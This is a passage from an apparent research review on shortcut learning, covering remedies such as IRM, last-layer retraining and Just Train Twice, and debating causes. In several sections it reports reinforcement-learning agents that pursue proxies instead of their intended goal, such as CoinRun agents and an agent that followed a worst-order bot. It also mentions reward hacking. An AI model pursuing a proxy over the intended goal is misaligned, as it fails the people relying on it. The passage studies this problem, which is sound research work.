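They repeated the last two steps with ten random selections and averaged the resulting weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Held-out examples worked much better than reused training examples. A likely reason is that the network had memorized some of the exceptions in its training set, so its features for those images did not reliably predict how it would treat new ones.

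### What retraining reveals

This method leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so they must already have contained the information needed to recognize the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested ordinary networks on birds against a plain gray background and found that the networks had learned the core feature, the bird, but underused it. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds images scored 73.8% on the worst group with backgrounds and 93.7% without them. Another network, trained on images in which the background always matched the bird, scored 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without them, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against gray.

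These networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of birds, so some of this knowledge may have come from pretraining. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the spurious feature and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% on the worst group. Yet a new last layer could still recover the harder feature with high accuracy when the bottom half showed another handwritten digit or a piece of clothing.

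It did this much less well when the bottom half showed a car or a truck. But when 1% or 5% of the training data were exceptions, it recovered even the vehicles almost as accurately as a network trained on them alone. This qualifies the evidence for simplicity bias, because a network's answers may depend entirely on the easy feature while its earlier layers represent the harder one too. The network is most likely to lack a good representation of the core feature when the shortcut never fails in training and is far easier to learn.

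Networks can also discard useful features before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) trained a new classifier on features selected from all layers and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

### Edited examples

Image editing can produce examples in which the shortcut fails, even if no such photographs exist. Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 64 CelebA images, half of them with edited hair. Kirichenko and colleagues combined editing with last-layer retraining. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer for nine broad categories. The model classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background but 86% on backgrounds from random other images. Retraining the layer on images with swapped backgrounds improved both results and also helped when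 the new backgrounds were paintings.

The same approach had less effect on the preference for texture over shape. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the original network's answer matched the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Reweighting existing features was evidently not enough here. Both methods also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 76.0% to 65.1% with last-layer retraining and to 60.3% with full training.

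### Several data environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature. It needs data from several environments and a record of which example came from which. Arjovsky and colleagues divide the network into a part Φ that extracts features and a classifier w that uses them. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

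subject to: w is the best classifier for the features Φ in every environment

Each condition is a training problem of its own, which makes the objective very hard to solve directly. In the practical version, Φ produces the final score, and w is just a number that multiplies it, fixed at 1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The derivative shows whether making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the training objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

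Colored MNIST shows why IRM discourages the use of color. For a rule that is right with probability p, the score that minimizes loss is log(p/(1 − p)). Color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so the best score differs between them, at about 1.4 and 2.2. Digit shape was right 75% of the time in both, so a score of about 1.1 is best in both. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with IRM that classified 66.9% of test images correctly, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training.

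Later work showed how much this success depended on favorable conditions. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyzed the method with unlimited data from each environment. For linear models, they proved that it finds the right predictor if

number of environments > number of dimensions of the unstable features

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses unstable features when there are too few environments relative to the number of such features. Some predictor that uses only unstable features then even has a lower training loss than the best predictor based on stable ones. Colored MNIST has two environments and essentially one unstable feature, color. The backgrounds of real photographs vary in far more ways, and few datasets have enough environments to match.

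More worryingly, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some nonlinear predictor can come very close to minimizing the practical IRM objective and behave almost exactly like the right predictor in the training environments, yet act like an ordinarily trained network in environments that are different enough. If the unstable correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. They did not prove that training would find such a predictor. They also extend their results to several proposed alternatives to IRM.

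### A comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether such methods help on a wider range of data. They used seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, or wildlife cameras at different sites. They trained 45,900 networks, each on all but one of a dataset's domains, and tested each on the domain left out. They gave ordinary training and eight specialized methods the same architectures and the same number of attempts to find good settings.

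When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0%, and group DRO, with domains as the groups, 65.5%. The best method, CORAL, reached only 67.2%. On four of the datasets, ordinary training also beat the best published averages for specialized methods. The researchers suspect that this was due to their larger network, varied image transformations and careful tuning. Earlier comparisons therefore probably made specialized methods look better by testing them against weak baselines.

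Even on Colored MNIST, IRM averaged 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% across the three possible test domains. IRM had a large advantage, 70.2% to 58.5%, only when the researchers chose the settings using data from the test domain. A developer who doesn't know how conditions will change would not have such data.

In six of this study's seven datasets, a new domain mainly changes how the images look. Only Colored MNIST was built so that the relation between a feature and the label changes. The study therefore doesn't show that specialized methods are useless against shortcuts. In Waterbirds, where researchers have labeled the spurious feature, group DRO and last-layer retraining clearly outperform ordinary training.

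### Learning from a first network's mistakes

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early mistakes should show which examples are exceptions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, based a method on this assumption:

1. Train a first network in the ordinary way, but stop before it can memorize the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set E.
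3. Train a second network on all the data, with each example in E repeated λ times.

The second network therefore minimizes

λ × (total loss on E) + (total loss on the other examples)

On Waterbirds, the method's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the rarest group, which made up 19.1% of the set but 1.2% of the training data. Many of the other errors were waterbirds on water, where the shortcut works. Removing those from the error set reduced worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so the method also helps by correcting the overall shortage of waterbirds.

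| Method | Who or what needs background labels? | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 60.0–74.9% | 97.0–98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images, to choose settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Group DRO | All training and validation images | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images, to train the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 94.2% |

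The scores for ordinary training vary by almost 15 points between studies, so the small gap between the last two methods means little. The original IRM paper did not test the method on Waterbirds.

### Newer methods for language models

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, also start from a first model's mistakes. They call the examples that a small model gets right the majority and those it gets wrong the minority. When the main model trains on a majority example xᵢ, the method picks a random minority example xⱼ with the same label and mixes their internal representations:

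z = (1 − λ) f(xᵢ) + λ f(xⱼ)

Here f is the part of the model that turns text into numbers, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The model must predict the shared label from z. Cues that appear only in the majority example become weaker, while features common to both examples remain.

The researchers tested BERT on sentence inference, fact checking and recognizing duplicate questions. On test sets where the usual shortcuts fail, average accuracy rose from 50.7% with ordinary training to 67.1%. Group DRO reached 63.2%, last-layer retraining 62.8% and Just Train Twice 62.2%. Accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed. Larger models also improved. One with three billion parameters went from 70.8% to 77.3% on a somewhat different set of tests. All of these models are older and much smaller than the leading language models of 2026.

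Korakakis and colleagues argue that their method also removes shortcuts from the model's internal representations, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured how easily a probe can extract word overlap. The score was 2.7 with their method and 2.9 with ordinary training, and each score varied by about 0.3 between runs.

For models that write out their reasoning, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, reduce the influence of examples that seem to teach the answer without the reasoning. They look at each example's gradient, the change it would make to the model. A is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the gradient on a trusted validation set, and R is the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning steps. With the paper's settings, the example's shortcut score S and weight are

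S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = e^(−3S)

An example with A = 0 and R = 0.7, for instance, has a score of 0.5 and keeps 22% of its influence. A second step, gradient surgery, removes parts of suspect examples' gradients.

Cao and colleagues tested this on three synthetic tasks in which 70% of the training examples followed a shortcut rule and 30% followed the true rule. On questions where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, average accuracy rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9%. Just Train Twice scored 19.0%, which is unsurprising because most of the examples followed the shortcut and had labels that contradicted the true rule. Group DRO scored 36.0%, and the best competing method, which removed suspicious examples, scored 54.6%. Reweighting alone reached 40.1%, so most of the gain required both steps.

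These results are hard to extend to real language models because the tested model had only 3.2 million parameters and each task came with 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule. The method uses those examples throughout training, but the comparison did not include training on them directly or using them to retrain the last layer. The surgery step is also puzzling because it removes the part of a suspect gradient that lies along the validation gradient, even when that part is slightly helpful.

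### When nobody knows the spurious feature

Just Train Twice uses no group labels in training, but developers still have to choose settings, such as when to stop training the first network. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group test accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Two other methods that train without group labels had similar drops. Very few labels may be enough to prevent this, though someone still has to know what to label. On Waterbirds, 119 labeled validation images worked as well as the full set of about 1,200, while about 60 gave a score of 76.0%.

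The assumption that a network learns the shortcut first can also fail. In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment with a faint extra pixel, the network learned the digit before the shortcut. A first network like that would make its mistakes on difficult digits, and repeating those would not discourage the shortcut. If the shortcut is right in every training example, the first network has no exceptions to get wrong. Mislabeled examples also end up in the error set.

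Last-layer retraining may be more practical in this situation than its need for balanced groups suggests, because the retraining examples have to break the misleading correlation but nobody needs to identify it. For example, a hospital could retrain the last layer of a pneumonia detector on its own labeled scans without knowing that the detector had relied on metal tokens. This would work only if the earlier layers already represented the disease well, and the new layer might still learn a shortcut in the hospital's own scans.

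Korakakis and colleagues tested interpolated learning on GLUE-X, a collection of language tasks with test data from unfamiliar sources and no shortcut labels. Average accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary training and 69.9% for the best competing method. The gain of about three points over ordinary training is much smaller than the 16-point gain on tests designed around known shortcuts, perhaps because shortcuts caused only some of the errors on the new data.

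Other methods try to make a network learn more features without saying which ones are spurious. Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large scores did this on CelebA, but they tuned it for the task. Whitening needs no group labels either, but it helps only if the shortcut's larger scale gives it an advantage. For agents, minimax regret training needs levels where pursuing the proxy doesn't achieve the goal, and a penalty for unnecessary tool calls needs a judge that can recognize them.

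## Do these failures share one underlying cause?

A classifier that finds cows by looking for grass, an agent that runs past the coin, and a language model that searches the web because of a tag in the prompt all follow cues that worked in training. If these failures share a cause, a remedy that addresses it in one setting should help in the others. Researchers have proposed three possible shared causes, but the failures may have different causes and merely look alike.

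### Four answers

One candidate is underspecification, where the intended rule and the shortcut fit the training data equally well. Teney and colleagues call it a root cause of shortcut learning, of failures under distribution shift and of adversarial vulnerability, where a tiny change to an image changes a network's answer. If so, a shortcut should disappear once training examples contradict it. Until then, copies of a network trained with different random seeds should often learn different rules.

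Geirhos and colleagues explain which rule a network learns by how easy each rule is to learn. They compare networks to speakers who shorten "airplane" to "plane", an example of what linguists call the principle of least effort. What is easy for a network depends on its architecture, training data, loss function and optimizer. If this preference for easy rules, known as simplicity bias, is the common cause, copies of a network should come to rely on the same cue, keep relying on it despite some contradicting examples, and learn it more easily than the core feature.

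Chang and Geng's argument about missing interventions suggests another cause, that a learner that only observes cannot tell a cause from a correlate. Some AI safety researchers, drawing on work by Robert Kirk and David Krueger, apply this idea to agents. They claim that goal misgeneralization is a direct consequence of causal confusion, the failure in which an imitator relies on the dashboard light to decide when to brake. In their terms, the CoinRun agent mistook a correlate of the reward, the right-hand end of the level, for its cause, the coin. They expect such mistakes when the correlate is easier to learn, so their view relies partly on simplicity bias. If missing interventions are the cause, learners that can act should discard false cues that passive learners keep.

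The comparison with causal confusion is imperfect. In the car, the light stops being a useful cue for when to brake because the network takes over the brakes, whereas in CoinRun someone other than the agent moves the coin. Langosco and colleagues also point out that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to estimate future reward correctly. Such an agent would act on a proxy despite having accurate information about what leads to reward.

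The remaining possibility is that the failures share a description but not a cause. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut only by the tests it passes and fails. They apply the term to rats that seemed to tell colors apart in a maze but were smelling the paint, to students who learn by rote for multiple-choice exams, and to reward hacking. This definition doesn't specify how a shortcut arises. If the causes differ, a fix for one failure should often have no effect on another.

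### A spurious feature with no better alternative

In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2024) argues that at least two mechanisms cause these failures in language models. In shortcut learning, the input contains a core feature, but a spurious one is easier to learn. In what McMilin calls an unspecified task, the input contains no core feature, and the model uses a spurious one as a "method of last resort".

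The test sentences had a missing pronoun, as in "In 1953, ___ was a teenager." Nothing in the sentence determines the person's gender, yet McMilin found that models ranging from BERT to GPT-4 Turbo predicted a gender that correlated with the date, or with the country when the sentence named one. Female pronouns were expected to become more likely for recent dates and for countries with greater equality between men and women.

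McMilin's explanation is selection bias:

date → included in the training text ← gender

Suppose that equal numbers of men and women lived in each of two periods. Texts from the early period mention 20 men and 5 women, and texts from the recent one mention 20 men and 15 women. Date and gender are unrelated in the population, but men make up 80% of the people mentioned in the early texts and 57% of those in the recent ones. In a simulation, selection like this strongly affected the relation between input and answer when the input contained no cause of the answer, but had little effect when the input contained a cause.

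A model can therefore rely on a spurious feature even when no better one is available, which simplicity bias alone does not explain. But the study doesn't rule out underspecification as Teney and colleagues define it, where several rules fit the training data. CoinRun is underspecified in this sense even though its core feature, the coin, is visible. McMilin also had no access to most of the models' training data, so the role of selection is a hypothesis. Older writers' use of "he" for people in general could produce a similar trend.

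### Testing the predictions

| Proposed cause | Networks learn a shortcut although some examples contradict it | The spurious cue is the more complex one | Agents act but follow a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Fits only if memorized exceptions count as part of the rule | Doesn't fit, because the data favored the spurious cue | Fits, because proxy and goal agreed in nearly all of training |
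| Simplicity bias | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits if the proxy is easier to learn, which the experiments seldom measured |
| Missing interventions | Fits in part, because the exceptions supplied the information without any intervention | Fits, because the networks only observed | Fits only if the agent could not change the right variable |
| No common cause | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last row counts for little, since the absence of a common cause is compatible with almost any set of results.

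Waterbirds is the standard example of a shortcut that some training examples contradict. Underspecification could still explain the result if the networks memorized the 240 mismatched images, because a rule of "background plus exceptions" would then fit the training set as well as a rule based on the bird. This explanation doesn't work for the XOR theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar, where every training example is new and the shortcut still dominates if exceptions are rare enough.

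The best example of a complex spurious cue comes from a variant of Colored MNIST. Networks with enough data memorized strip patterns, which predicted the labels better than the digit did when combined with color. Marty and colleagues' compression account allows for this, but ease of learning then no longer decides the outcome. Geirhos and colleagues mention fine image patterns that are almost invisible to people, which also seem complex. These are weaker evidence against simplicity bias, since a network may easily learn a pattern that people struggle to see.

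Agents often follow proxies even though they can act on their environment. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit several places in a certain order. During training, a bot that visited them in the right order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that took the worst possible order, the agent still followed, although it could observe its own past rewards and could go elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that their agents had not simply lost their skills. When the agents failed to achieve the true goal, they generally still achieved the proxy, which the researchers had never used in training.

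A lack of interventions could still explain the failures despite these results, if the explanation is that the agent must intervene on the variable that separates the proxy from the goal. The agent would then lack the information to tell the two apart, which it could get from interventions or from examples that contradict the proxy. This version of the explanation is hard to distinguish from underspecification.

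A more direct test is to keep the training method and the cue the same and change only the correlation between the cue and the correct answer. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) did this with models trained by reinforcement learning to rate image quality. The prompt contained a cue, such as a numerical hint. The cue predicted the average human rating in one version of the training data and was independent of it in the other. After training on the correlated version, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.88 when numerical hints were accurate and about zero when they were reversed. After training on the independent version, changing the hint moved the ratings by less than 0.01. Models trained on correlated cues also relied on cues that expressed no judgment about quality, but less strongly.

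The same kind of fix works for models that learn from preferences. A tie is a pair of equally good answers. If half the labels favor each answer, the loss is lowest when the model scores them equally, so any weight on a feature that differs between them, such as length, raises the loss. *Selective Tie Learning* cites evidence that adding ties reduces overall reliance on spurious features. These results support underspecification as a cause in reinforcement learning and preference training, but they don't explain why models rely more on one cue than another.

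### The same mistake under two training signals

The logarithmic loss that classifiers and language models minimize in pretraining is called cross-entropy, while reinforcement learners maximize expected reward. A choice between two answers shows how this difference could affect shortcuts. Let z be the score margin, the correct answer's score minus the other's, and let p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) be the probability of the correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is p. The gradients that push the margin up are

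cross-entropy: d(log p)/dz = 1 − p

expected reward: dp/dz = p(1 − p)

| Probability of the correct answer | Push under cross-entropy | Push under expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The gradients of cross-entropy and expected reward both nearly vanish when a shortcut confidently gives the right answer, so gradient starvation is possible under either objective. When the shortcut is confidently wrong, however, the gradient is 0.99 under cross-entropy but only 0.0099 under expected reward, which is no larger than for an example the model already gets right.

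Suppose that a model can use only one cue, which is correct in 95% of examples, and follows it with probability q. The net push toward the cue is

cross-entropy: 0.95(1 − q) − 0.05q = 0.95 − q

expected reward: 0.95q(1 − q) − 0.05q(1 − q) = 0.9q(1 − q)

Under cross-entropy, the model's reliance on the cue stops growing when q reaches 0.95. Each exception still has an influence of 0.95 then, which could help the model learn another feature if one became available. Under expected reward, training keeps increasing the model's reliance on the cue until q approaches 1, by which point the exceptions have almost no influence.

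The same weakness appears in a full-size image classifier. *Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) treats a classifier as a reinforcement learner that picks a label and earns a reward of 1 if the label is correct. Because the correct label is known, a program can calculate the gradient of expected reward exactly instead of estimating it by trial and error. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 trained this way gave the correct label an average probability of 4.2%, compared with 62% when trained with cross-entropy at the same learning rate. Osband attributes the gap to the low weight this gradient gives to examples the classifier is far from getting right, although that learning rate may also have suited cross-entropy better.

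When many labels are wrong, the low weight helps. On MNIST with at least 20% of the labels flipped, the exact gradient of expected reward led to fewer errors than cross-entropy. Exceptions to a shortcut look much like wrong labels to a network that hasn't learned the core feature, so a training signal that tolerates wrong labels might also leave shortcuts uncorrected, though Osband did not test this.

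This simple case leaves out much of reinforcement learning, including exploration. A reinforcement learner usually has to find the correct answer by trial and error. At p = 0.01, eight attempts include a correct one only about 8% of the time, and otherwise they all earn the same reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that a small gradient can mean either that a policy is nearly optimal or that it rarely visits the states where it could do better. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) notes that when a policy is nearly deterministic, the gradient can become so small that the learner takes too long to change its behavior.

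In tasks with many steps, the learner also has the problem of working out which actions led to the reward. According to *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022), policy gradients are slow to unlearn earlier behavior, and the delay compounds as the chain of decisions gets longer. The paper replaces the usual update with a cross-entropy update toward the action that currently looks best. The new update solved hard planning tasks on which policy gradients failed to find the best policy in a reasonable time.

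The simple case also leaves out factors that could make shortcuts easier to unlearn than it suggests. GRPO, the algorithm in Yang and colleagues' tool-use experiment, normally divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. In the idealized case, this changes the push from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)), which at p = 0.01 raises it from about 0.01 to about 0.1. An agent may also find exceptions by exploring, while a classifier is limited to those in its dataset.

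### One task, several training objectives

If the training signal matters, the same data should produce different rules under different objectives. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small transformers trained from scratch. One task was to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. A network could learn to move either the main clause's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules move "does" in "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait". In "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the main-clause rule moves "does", while the first-auxiliary rule moves "doesn't". The training data contained no questions made from sentences of this second kind.

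Networks trained with each objective were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of questions. On the new kind, where the first-auxiliary rule scores 0%, networks trained to predict every word of both the statement and the question (full language modeling) averaged about 75%. Networks trained to predict only the question, the missing verbs or a single label did worse. Across five tasks, only full language modeling consistently led to the correct rule. On the question task, the difference also appeared in a GRU, an older recurrent design. The choice of objective may explain why *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), which trained networks to predict only the output, found a preference for the simpler rule.

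Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a rule based on sentence structure may be the simpler one for a network that has to predict whole sentences. They found some support for this by comparing how compactly different grammars could account for the data. If they are right, the network still has a simplicity bias, but which rule is simplest depends on what else it has to predict.

The experiment also supports underspecification as an explanation. The researchers switched off selected parts of one partly trained network and found a smaller network inside it that always followed the correct rule, and another that always followed the first-auxiliary rule. They then expanded the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fitted only the correct rule. The full network learned that rule, and an extensive search no longer found a smaller network that followed the other one.

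*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised training on good answers with DPO and KTO, which also learn from rejected answers, in Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers added spurious features, such as an irrelevant date in the preferred answers, to 10% or 90% of the training data. DPO and KTO did better on arithmetic, while supervised training did better on most questions about documents, scoring about 40 to 48% compared with 30 to 34%. Raising the share of data with spurious features from 10% to 90% sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly.

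These results seem to favor different causes for different tasks, but the evidence is weak. The methods may differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much a model relies on that feature. A counterfactual test that adds or removes the date would measure this reliance directly. Also, none of the three methods had the model learn from the results of its own attempts.

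Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation. Agents with the same policy architecture learned to reach locations in simulated buildings, either by PPO or by copying the shortest paths. The imitator did better on routes it had trained on, but PPO reached the goal more often on new routes and in new buildings. With 2,000 more example routes per building, the imitator nearly matched PPO on a measure that rewards short paths, but it still reached the goal less often. Song suggests that PPO benefits from combining parts of its failed attempts. Acting seems to have helped, but the agents learned from different data and the task had no planted cue, so the study doesn't show whether reinforcement learning reduces reliance on a shortcut.

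### One set of cues, several architectures

Experiments that vary the architecture are better controlled. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple objects whose color, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images in which these cues indicated different labels. If an object's size indicated label 1, its shape label 2 and its color label 3, an answer of 3 would suggest that the network relied on color.

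A simple feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer all relied mostly on color, with little variation over ten random starts. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These cues didn't fully explain the networks' accuracy, so the photographs probably contained another, unlabeled cue. The networks shared these preferences even though the task didn't favor any cue. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the shared order to simplicity, because the preferred cues take less information to describe.

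How much an image classifier relies on shortcuts does vary with its architecture. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to four image datasets and measured how far accuracy fell without them. It fell more for vision transformers than for convolutional or simple feedforward networks. A lower learning rate reduced the reliance in all three designs. Together, the two studies suggest that the same cues tend to be easy for different image classifiers to learn, but that architecture and training settings affect how much the classifiers depend on them.

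No experiment seems to have given the same task and cues to a classifier, a reinforcement learner and a language model. Researchers could use CoinRun for part of this comparison. They could train one network to imitate an expert that always collects the coin and another by reward, then vary the share of training levels in which the coin is away from the wall. The gradient comparison implies that the imitator would need fewer such levels to learn to pursue the coin. If the reinforcement learner needed fewer, the benefit of exploring would have outweighed its weaker response to exceptions.
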